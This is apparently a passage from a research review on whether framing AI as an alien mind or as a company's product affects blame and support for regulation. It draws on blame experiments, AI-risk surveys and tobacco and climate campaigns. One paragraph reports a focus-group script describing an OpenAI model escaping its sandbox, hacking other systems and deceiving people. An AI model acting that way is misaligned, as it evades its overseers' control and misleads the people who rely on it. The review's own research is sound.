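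Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire that starts when a Mrs. Smith's napkin touches a candle. The accounts differed only in the form of the verbs. Students who read the agentive account, whose verbs presented her as causing the fire, blamed her more (4.83 compared with 4.01 out of 7, d = 0.53). They also thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 compared with $689).

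In a second experiment, 179 students learned how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs. Smith. Those who read the agentive account still made her pay 26 percent more than the others did. The wording therefore affected the penalty even when students had the same information about blame. This matters for governing developers because a duty to pay is closer to a binding rule than a feeling that somebody is at fault.

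The third experiment was about the singer Justin Timberlake, who exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television during the 2004 Super Bowl. The 589 participants divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Those who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39 percent, compared with 30 percent among those who read that "part of the bodice tore". Nearly all of the difference came from chance, which received 34 percent in the first group and 43 percent in the second, while Jackson's share did not differ significantly. The wording also did not affect the size of the fine people wanted for Jackson or for the broadcaster, CBS. In this case, at least, naming one actor made people blame chance less but did not excuse the others.

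*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments with larger samples. Both replicated in English with American adults, but the results in Croatian were mixed. According to a master's thesis, *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), the effects in the first English experiment were d = 0.58 for blame and 0.47 for payment. In Croatian, the effect on blame was only 0.18, and there was no detectable effect on payment.

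Posavec also tested 13 new accidents on 462 Croatian speakers. The wording changed blame in four of them and punishment in none. Nobody seems to have tested as wide a range of accidents in English, so the English result is well supported for the accident with Mrs. Smith's napkin but may not extend to accidents in general. Readers might also react less to grammar when the actor is a well-known company, although the Super Bowl experiment suggests that familiarity with an event does not remove the effect.

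### A mind that somebody made

Comparing AI to aliens suggests both that it has a mind and that nobody made it, and these two ideas could affect blame separately. Almost all the experiments with AI and robots varied how much mind or independence the machine seemed to have, and none varied whether it had a maker.

| Study | What varied | Humans whom participants could blame | Effect on those humans |
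|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, Study 2 | Plain or humanlike AI | Programmer, company, government | No significant change |
| Joo, Study 3 | Plain or humanlike AI | The same, plus the management team | Company's share perhaps lower |
| Epstein and colleagues | AI as tool or agent | Technologist, artist, curator, crowd | Technologist up, artist down |
| Dawtry and Callan | "Machine" or "autonomous robot" | Safety manager | No change |
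| Furlough and colleagues | Robot's autonomy | Person working with the robot | Down |
| Kawai and colleagues | Agency people saw in the robot | The participant | Up, as a correlation |

Joo told every participant in Study 2 that a university had developed Tay, and every participant in Study 3 that Videy had planned and paid for Tony. Epstein and colleagues asked both of their groups about the technologist. These experiments are therefore closer to Harari's remark that the threat is coming from California than to Russell's message from space. They suggest that a speaker can describe AI as a mind with its own aims without doing much to excuse its developer, as long as the audience keeps the developer in mind. They did not test what happens when the audience forgets the developer, which is what critics of the alien comparison mostly fear. The experiments on napkins and costumes come closest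 to testing this, because their non-agentive versions played down the human cause, and people then assigned less blame and smaller penalties.

Pauketat and colleagues divided the idea of a mind further, into autonomy and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). They measured support for bans on advanced AI, which Joo and Epstein's group did not, but they did not measure blame. Describing their assistant Corion as autonomous made AI in general seem more harmful but did not detectably increase support for bans. The results for sentience were inconsistent. In an experiment with 256 people, those who read that Corion could feel "intense pleasure" at a cool breeze were more in favour of bans (d = 0.30). Describing Corion as sentient slightly reduced support in an experiment with 741 people and had no effect in the largest, with 1,451. What people believe about an AI's inner life does not seem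 to reliably affect how far they want to restrict the technology.

A direct test would need four versions of the same accident. Each would describe the AI as either an ordinary program or a mind with its own aims, and would either say that a named company had chosen to build it or say only that it had appeared. Participants would then rate the company's blame on a separate scale and say whether such companies should need a licence or pay for the damage. If omitting the company lowers these ratings but describing the AI as a mind does not, campaigners could talk about alien minds without this effect, provided they also say who is building them.

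The order of the questions would matter too. Asking "How much is the company at fault?" reminds people that there is a company, which could undo the effect of leaving it out of the story. The experiments by Joo and by Epstein and colleagues have this weakness, since they gave participants a list of the humans involved, which somebody who hears about an alien intelligence on the radio wouldn't have. Researchers could get closer to that situation by first asking people to say in their own words who caused the harm and who should do something about it, and counting how many mention the company unprompted.

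## Survey experiments on AI warnings and support for regulation

Some critics think that warnings of human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of Nature, who urged people in 2023 to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If these critics are right, a warning about arriving aliens could hinder governance by making voters lose interest in rules on the products companies already sell, even if nobody blames developers any less.

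Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

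Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing different outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-values account for the large number of hypotheses, 69 of which Hoes and Gilardi had registered.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
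| Capability of causing existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | < .01 | < .01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | < .01 | .01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | .04 | .25 |
| Capability of causing present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | < .01 | < .01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | .02 | .22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | .27 | .56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | .03 | .37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | .59 | .71 |
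| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | < .01 | .051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | .45 | .67 |

The headlines made an AI catastrophe seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably make people less worried about present harms, and in the February experiment people became slightly more worried. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in May, which just missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, people in all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones.

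This is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not make people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about politics, where attention is limited. Someone can rate two dangers highly on separate scales and still write to her representative about only one, and a legislature has time to consider only some bills.

Hoes and Gilardi measured support for action by asking about a petition for responsible AI development and, in May, also about AI governance and policies. But their article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so it does not show whether extinction headlines changed support for regulating companies.

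### Willingness to act

*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who campaign about it. In March 2026 the group ran a preregistered randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, environmental damage made people most willing to act, with an index score of 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores seem to be relative to the highest-scoring harm, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act.

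More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of demand for rules than a rating of concern, but this figure covers the whole sample, so it can't show which harms persuaded people to sign.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People are usually angry at someone who could have acted otherwise, which fits a company taking risks for profit better than a fleet of aliens. If anger causes action, the developer frame has an advantage. But the link between anger and action is a correlation, and people who are already politically active may be quicker to anger.

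*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans ranked the dangers in a similar way. In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that were most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth.

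This method only compares the messages with each other, so the ranking would look the same whether all 18 messages moved people to act or none did. Individual wordings also affected the results. One message about an AI therapist, written as a story, did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health. With only three messages on each theme, a better message about extinction might also have changed that theme's rank. The researchers did not ask about support for any particular rule.

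Although the jobs theme succeeded, it may not lead people to demand regulation. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of a political response, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. One would expect this from Weisel and Zultan's games, in which players who felt threatened as individuals contributed less to the group.

Both sources suggest that extinction warnings have failed over time, but they disagree about the trend in concern about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that it stayed at about 60 percent, while the LessWrong essay says it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Both cite the same five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works.

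Google searches are a little more informative. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction in May 2023, and again during that year's international summit on AI safety. They rose in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit that followed. Unlike the statement on extinction, that story had a victim and a defendant, but one episode cannot show whether either difference mattered.

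The alien comparison might work better than a plain statement about extinction because it is easier to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends analogies that people can easily imagine. It describes a test in which the most compelling account featured an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That account was also the only invented one; the others came from news reports.

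### Corporate power and the race with China

Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* used focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults to test a message close to the developer frame. Of the ways of presenting regulation it tested, only "reining in billionaire tech power" appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform party. This suggests that naming powerful people need not make AI a partisan issue, but it does not show that the message increased support for a particular law.

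In the United States, the research firm Engagious combined a story about a dangerous machine with the name of its developer. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

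In August the script instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Many participants were horrified and no longer found catastrophe far-fetched. They brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood. These listeners could evidently think of AI as both a hostile machine and OpenAI's product.

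The groups also discussed specific rules, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. In the July round, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

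Conservatives worried about China more than liberals did. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They saw rivalry with China as a reason to want a treaty, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to unite the two countries against a common danger.

Engagious did not randomly assign people to different scripts, though, so its results are weaker evidence than an experiment's. The people in the August groups may have differed from those in July, and other parts of the script had changed too. The firm also did not compare reactions to the same warning with and without a mention of China, so it could not learn whether talk of a race makes people want treaties or faster development.

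### Support that is already high

Messages have little room to increase support for rules that most people already favour. In a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and Democrats and Republicans differed by only five points. Support for oversight ranged across the survey's framings from 59 percent, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78 percent. But these framings also described different policies, so the range does not isolate the effect of wording.

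The off-switch figure comes from a question that asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some people agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. The figure is also little evidence of how much respondents care. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A warning could therefore help by making supporters care more, but that effect would not show up in answers to a question about whether they support a rule.

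Events may change opinions more than messages do. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. This rise followed the release of a commercial product rather than anything resembling an external attack, although other events that year may also have contributed to it.

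### Risk, trust and who should be in charge

Surveys can also show which beliefs go with support for regulation, and so which ones a warning would have to change. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, they randomly combined features into complete proposals and asked people to choose between them. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or the companies themselves, and worked either nationally or internationally.

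People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for those that put innovation first. Their preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. They had no clear preference between governments and companies on proposals about AI in the workplace.

Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the rules, not the warning, so their evidence on fear is correlational. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. Comparing AI to an alien mind might make it seem less predictable and so increase support for putting safety first.

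The results are less encouraging for international cooperation. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Neither group preferred international rules, even though these are the two countries whose agreement matters most. In theory a common enemy could change that, but the survey did not test this because respondents had read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks.

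Trust might matter as well as fear. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning advanced systems, as were people who trusted the government. Those who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. If these relationships are causal, a campaigner could increase support for restrictions without making AI seem more dangerous, by giving people reasons to distrust its developers, which a story about aliens does not do.

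However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relationship between support for regulation and trust in technology firms or governments. They asked whether AI "requires regulation" in general, while Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans. Distrust of companies may matter only for the harsher measures, but this is a guess, because the two surveys also differ in countries and dates.

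*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing European Union rules were adequate, and that political ideology affected support mostly through this judgement. Explaining what the law fails to cover might therefore increase support for regulation more than making the danger sound more frightening. Bullock and colleagues also cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a description of AI replacing workers increased support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology.

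Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and about 120 AI experts who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organizations or non-governmental organizations. About 26 percent of the voters and 15 percent of the experts chose technology companies. The voters also wanted slower development than the experts did and thought an existential catastrophe was more likely.

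The experts may not be typical of their field, because only 1.5 percent of the 8,000 people the researchers emailed took part. The word "manage" is also ambiguous. A voter who chose companies might trust them to regulate themselves, or might think that whoever creates a danger should have to deal with it. The first view would suggest opposition to binding duties, and the second would suggest support. The preference for international management is easier to interpret, and the voters expressed it without first hearing a story about an enemy of all humanity.

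### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at the beginning and end. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50 to 70 percent. The median overstates the shift, because respondents chose from broad ranges and 61 percent of them stayed in the same one. The average rose by only 6 points.

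People who had known little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The share of all respondents who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

These results cannot isolate the effect of framing, because everyone attended the same event, which consisted of a 13-minute talk, about 35 minutes of conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Any of these could have changed people's minds, as could being around others who had chosen to attend a talk with that title. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. To measure the effect of framing, the organizers would have had to randomly assign people to different versions of the talk, one about an alien mind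 and one about the companies building it.

The event was not a good example of the external-threat frame. The book's title makes the disaster depend on somebody building the AI, and survey respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded". Respondents could also agree that the risk should be a global priority without committing to support a rule on those companies.

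### Fear and something to do about it

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford that comes closer to measuring how a warning affects support for rules on developers. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, or no article. One covered only the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The article that covered only the dangers raised the share of people who called the risk of extinction "extremely high" from 2 to 9 percent.

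All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were not significant. In Johanna's analysis, the hopeful article did well partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Fear may therefore be enough to make people want to stop something, while support for a new agency also depends on believing it would work.

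The experiment had only one article of each kind, so the articles may have differed in more than emotion. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses. But its result for the agency is consistent with a much larger body of research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 248 samples totalling 27,372 people, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had a fairly small average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (d = 0.29). The appeals worked better when they also told people how they could do something effective about the danger, and when they recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one.

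Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This counts against one explanation Trippenbach and colleagues give for the weakness of extinction messages, that reminders of death make people defensive. However, much of the research on fear appeals concerns health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by quitting smoking. Nobody can personally opt out of an AI catastrophe, but campaigners can still ask for a single action, such as a signature or a call to a representative.

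None of these experiments tested the same AI warning with and without the alien comparison, so the comparison's effect on support for regulation can only be inferred. Research on fear appeals suggests that the comparison would be weak on its own because it does not tell listeners what to do. Licensing and lawsuits, which can be used to regulate companies, would not work against an alien fleet. In Russell's story, humanity should obviously prepare, but it is not clear how. Listeners who conclude that the arrival is inevitable may do nothing, and the Seismic Foundation's respondents already tended to see AI as something that happens to them.

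People who compare AI to aliens usually also propose a remedy, and the remedies Harari, Yudkowsky and Hinton proposed are all rules for AI developers. A speaker who wants to give a frightened audience something to do therefore has to change the subject from aliens to developers.

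## Tobacco and climate campaigns that named the producers

Anti-smoking campaigners in the United States shifted their focus in a similar way around 1990, when California began to spend a substantial part of its advertising budget on ads about the conduct of tobacco companies. One advertisement, "Nicotine Soundbites", showed executives telling Congress in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

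Florida followed in 1998 with a campaign called "truth", described in the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020). The campaign's slogan was "Their brand is lies. Our brand is Truth." The advertisements were vague about who "they" were because a "vilification clause" barred Florida from using the campaign's funding against tobacco companies. The $200 million came from the companies' 1997 settlement of a lawsuit by the state, and they had insisted on the clause. It lapsed in September 1998, because Texas had obtained a settlement without one and Florida was entitled to equally good terms.

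The national truth campaign, which began in 2000, also grew out of a settlement, between the companies and 46 states. Lawsuits had forced the companies to pay before either campaign's advertisements attacked them, so the campaigns cannot have caused the settlements that funded them. Both campaigns also aimed to stop teenagers smoking rather than to win new laws. They are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a named villain than of whether naming one leads to binding rules.

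### Effects on young smokers

*Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) analysed a series of telephone surveys in Florida, each of about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17. The share who smoked fell by 31 percent between September 1998 and May 2001. After the state cut almost all the campaign's funding, smoking continued to fall for a while, but between 2004 and 2006 it rose by 21 percent among those aged 16 or over. That rise is only borderline significant on a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .11. The surveys had no comparison state, and youth smoking was falling nationally during the campaign.

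Evaluators of the national campaign, truth, could make a better comparison because some television markets received much more of the advertising than others. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates social programmes, describes an evaluation based on annual surveys of about 50,000 school students. In 2002, 18.0 percent of the students smoked, and the evaluators estimated that 19.6 percent would have smoked without the campaign. If that is right, the campaign caused 22 percent of the fall in student smoking since 1999 and reduced the number of young smokers by about 300,000.

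But markets did not receive the advertising at random. Urban areas, which tend to have fewer smokers, received more of it. This could make the campaign look more effective than it was, although the evaluators adjusted for income, education and cigarette prices. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) describes an attempt to avoid this problem with a randomized trial, in which some communities were randomly chosen to receive extra truth advertising. Awareness of the campaign was only modestly higher in those communities, and smoking and attitudes did not differ significantly. The study included only seven communities, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

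Davis and colleagues then compared individual students. Those who often remembered seeing truth had 25 percent lower odds of starting to smoke than those who rarely or never did. Students who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign the tobacco industry sponsored, were more likely to start intending to smoke soon. Its advertisements presented smoking as a personal decision and showed model teenagers explaining why they had decided against it. This fits the idea that blaming producers works better than appealing to individuals, but students who dislike smoking may also pay more attention to advertisements that attack it. One of the four researchers worked for the foundation that ran truth.

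Any effect may also have been short-lived. Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, followed American students for a year or two after they left school. Students who at 18 lived in markets with more anti-smoking advertising were no less likely to start smoking at 19 or 20.

If the campaign succeeded, blaming the industry may not have been the reason. Pechmann and Reibling (2006), in *Antismoking advertisements for youths*, randomly assigned 1,725 Californian students to watch a television programme with different advertisements. Advertisements attacking the industry did not significantly reduce students' intention to smoke. Those showing young victims of serious tobacco-related diseases did, except among students with conduct disorder, and they also turned students against the industry. In "Body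 Bags", a well-known truth advertisement, teenagers pile 1,200 body bags, representing a day's deaths from tobacco, outside a tobacco company's headquarters. The advertisement both draws attention to victims and blames the industry, so an evaluation of the whole campaign cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Support for rules on the industry

Evidence on regulation is scarcer and less consistent. In California, young people who had seen more of the state's campaign in 1998 disliked the industry more and were more supportive of restricting tobacco marketing, according to the National Cancer Institute. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* reports that young adults in states with aggressive anti-industry campaigns had 1.6 times the odds of believing cigarette companies lie.

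*Adolescent Support for Tobacco Control Policies and Associations with Tobacco Denormalization Beliefs* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) discusses an American study that compared the amount of anti-smoking advertising in each television market with support for specific tobacco rules, using a survey of about 103,000 adults in 2001 and 2002. Support for banning smoking in all indoor public places was about 2 percentage points higher with an average amount of state advertising than with none. Advertisements attacking the industry and those about the harm smoking does to other people both contributed to this difference. But the advertisements attacking the industry had no detectable link with support for a ban on tobacco advertising.

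The advertisements that blamed companies were associated with support for a rule about where customers could smoke, but not for a rule about what companies could do. Anger at an industry therefore may not turn into demands to regulate it. The national truth campaign had no detectable link with support for either policy, though it was aimed at teenagers and the survey covered adults.

Chen and colleagues' own survey, of 13,964 secondary school students in Hong Kong, is more encouraging. They asked whether the tobacco industry was respectable and whether it tried to get young people to smoke. Among students who did not smoke, those who distrusted the industry more were more likely to support every one of 14 proposed policies, including higher tobacco taxes and a ban on displaying cigarettes in shops. Among smokers, distrust was linked to support for only two or three. With only 718 smokers,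 the analysis may have missed some links, but distrust was also more weakly related to the total number of policies smokers supported. These are correlations, and students who already wanted strict rules may have come to distrust the industry for that reason.

### Blaming consumers, companies or another country

Oil companies have tended to describe climate change as something their customers cause. A Harvard analysis reported by Time found that ExxonMobil's public statements since the mid-2000s emphasized consumers and their demand for energy, while its internal documents focused on fossil fuels. Packaging companies did something similar in a 1971 advertisement, in which a weeping Native American looks at a littered landscape while the narrator says, "People start pollution. People can stop it."

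In *Playing the blame game* (2024), Mayer and Kohl tested how 113 people's support for rules was affected by a message blaming plastic waste on either consumers or manufacturers. People who read that consumers were to blame were less willing to support rules holding consumers accountable. Support for rules on manufacturers did not differ significantly between the groups. With so few participants, the margin of error for the effect size d is about 0.37 either way, so the experiment could have missed a small or even a moderate effect. It is therefore better evidence that people resist rules when a message blames them than that blaming a company helps to regulate it.

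Mayer and Kohl also review experiments on other environmental problems.

| Problem | Message | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food waste | Blamed consumers | Blamed grocery shops | Less confidence that one could prevent waste |
| Animal suffering | Blamed consumers | Blamed the meat industry | Meat eaters less likely to see veganism as a moral issue |
| Climate change, United States | Blamed China | Blamed the United States | More concern about climate change |
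| Air pollution, South Korea | Blamed local sources, including restaurants | Blamed China | Restaurant owners more willing to reduce their own pollution |

The last two experiments are the most relevant to a race between countries. Blaming China made Americans more worried about the climate, but blaming China for dirty air made Korean restaurant owners less willing to address their own share of it. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies measured different things in different countries, but they suggest that a warning about Chinese AI could increase Americans' fear while reducing their interest in regulating American companies.

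Messages that describe climate change as a danger, without blaming anyone, also have a poor record. Dechezleprêtre and Stantcheva (2022) surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them educational videos. Videos about the effects of climate change did not increase support for climate policies, but videos explaining how the policies work and who benefits did. As with fear appeals, people wanted a remedy that would work. Their support depended mainly on whether they thought a policy would reduce emissions, whether it would hurt poor households, and how much it would cost their own household.

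People's views on climate policy correlated with their political leanings, among other characteristics, but even together these characteristics, including education, did not predict an individual's views well. The videos covered effects and policies rather than who was to blame, so the surveys do not show whether blaming oil companies would push left and right further apart. In Britain, reining in technology billionaires has cross-party appeal, which suggests that blaming AI companies need not have that effect.

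### The same harm from nature and from people

Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, report four experiments in which people judged the same bad outcome more harshly if humans had caused it. For example, participants rated an oil spill that killed the same number of birds as worse when people had caused the spill than when nature had. Mayer and Kohl describe another experiment, in which people who read about environmental damage caused by humans were more likely to sign a petition against plastic in the sea than people who read about natural damage.

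These results favour the developer frame over any description that makes AI sound like a storm or an earthquake. If people see AI's arrival as a fixed event that nobody chose, they may accept harm from it that they would resent from a company. But alien invaders, unlike natural disasters, have intentions, as companies do, and people might judge harm from a hostile mind at least as severely as harm from a careless firm. Siegrist and Sütterlin compared harm caused by people with harm caused by nature, so their experiments don't show whether an alien would provoke more or less anger than OpenAI.

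Such judgements also depend on more than human origin. When Siegrist and Sütterlin gave people identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, people judged nuclear power more negatively. Humans build both, so human origin can't explain the difference. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute it to the feelings people already had about each technology. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot might likewise judge it leniently after reading a report about its dangers, even if the report names the company that made it.

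### How attacks on companies backfired

Companies that can afford lobbyists and lawyers fight back. In California, R.J. Reynolds threatened to sue over the advertisement "Nicotine Soundbites", and the governor's administration took it off the air despite pleas from health groups. In 2003 R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard sued the state, arguing among other things that the campaign had damaged their reputations and their right to a fair trial. The courts rejected these claims.

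A gentler campaign might not have avoided such opposition, because companies seem to react to the threat to their sales whether or not an advertisement accuses them. In the 1980s Minnesota started the first statewide paid anti-smoking campaign, to promote non-smoking among young people. The industry's lobbying organization still called the plan behind it "a revolutionary attack on our industry". Tobacco companies increased their lobbying spending in Minnesota from an average of $63,000 a year in the early 1980s to about $230,000 a year between 1987 and 1992. In 1993 the governor ended the campaign, citing a budget crisis. Cigarette consumption per person rose by 3 percent over the next few years while the national rate fell.

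Dislike of big companies can also turn people against regulation. In one nationally representative survey experiment, some participants read that large firms adapt to climate rules easily while small ones struggle. They supported the rules less than people who read nothing on the subject, and less than people who read that the costs depend on how much a firm pollutes. Public hostility to OpenAI or Google could likewise reduce support for a licensing law if opponents persuade voters that only the largest companies can afford to comply. A campaigner who attacks these companies would therefore do well to explain why the law would cost OpenAI or Google more than it would cost a start-up.

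Blame can also spread from a company to its customers. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* describes evidence, mostly from qualitative studies, that efforts to make tobacco unacceptable have contributed to the stigma against people who still smoke. Those efforts included smoking bans as well as attacks on the industry, so the attacks may not have caused the stigma.

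Even a binding duty can have the opposite of its intended effect. From 1967, American broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. They showed about one for every three advertisements, and smoking fell at once. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, which also ended the broadcasters' duty to air anti-smoking messages. Tobacco companies moved their money to billboards and sports sponsorship, and consumption began to rise again.

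### How far AI companies resemble tobacco companies

Tobacco companies denied a harm they knew about, and the truth campaign drew much of its material from their deceit. In the states that attacked the industry most aggressively, young adults had twice the odds of believing that companies deny cigarettes are addictive. The odds ratio for believing that companies lie was slightly smaller. Campaigners cannot use the accusation of denial in the same way against AI executives who have publicly warned of human extinction, but they can accuse them of knowingly taking the risk. Some people may find that worse than denial, while others may give the executives credit for honesty. The tobacco studies do not show which reaction is more common.

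Tobacco companies eventually began to present themselves as reformed and as part of the solution, while trying to influence policy through networks that outsiders found hard to trace. This is another reason to judge an AI company's warnings by the rules it supports and opposes.

AI also has many more satisfied users than cigarettes had in Chen and colleagues' survey, where only about 5 percent of the students smoked. The weaker results among smokers suggest that distrust of a company increases support for rules less among its customers. People who depend on AI at work may take an attack on its maker as criticism of themselves, and the experiments on food and plastic suggest that this would make them defensive. But the comparison with smokers is imperfect, because many tobacco policies are meant to stop people smoking, while safety tests or liability for AI developers could let users keep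 a product they like. The American advertisements about harm to other people may be a better model, since an AI catastrophe would also harm people who never used the technology.

The biggest difference from tobacco is that the worst harms feared from AI have not happened yet. The truth campaign could cite 1,200 deaths a day, and the most effective advertisements in Pechmann and Reibling's study showed young people who were already ill, whereas a campaign about extinction has no victims to show. Campaigners can point to people whom AI products have already harmed, as news reports did with Adam Raine, but voters might then demand rules for chatbots used by teenagers rather than for the training of more powerful models. AI catastrophe is more like climate change, where describing future damage did little to increase support for policy. The finding about explaining how a rule would work and who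 would pay for it is more likely to carry over to AI than the truth campaign's effect on smoking, because such explanations require neither a present victim nor a company that lied.

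## What warnings and news reports say about who is responsible

If describing AI as alien draws attention away from its developers, people who describe it that way should say little about the companies and ask little of them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 6 September, is an unusual test of this because Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and helps build the systems he describes. He expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of developing their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and is concerned that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

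The table sorts the essay by Entman's four functions of framing and lists whom Pachocki names under each.

| Function | Pachocki's account | Whom he names |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI may not carry human values into new situations, and researchers are losing a way to check | OpenAI, whose own tests show the loss |
| Cause | Ever more computing power, applied to systems that grow | OpenAI in some sentences, nobody in others |
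| Moral judgement | Racing ahead at all costs is "absurd" | Nobody |
| Remedy | Voluntary slowdowns, then mandatory safety standards | All AI labs, auditors and governments |

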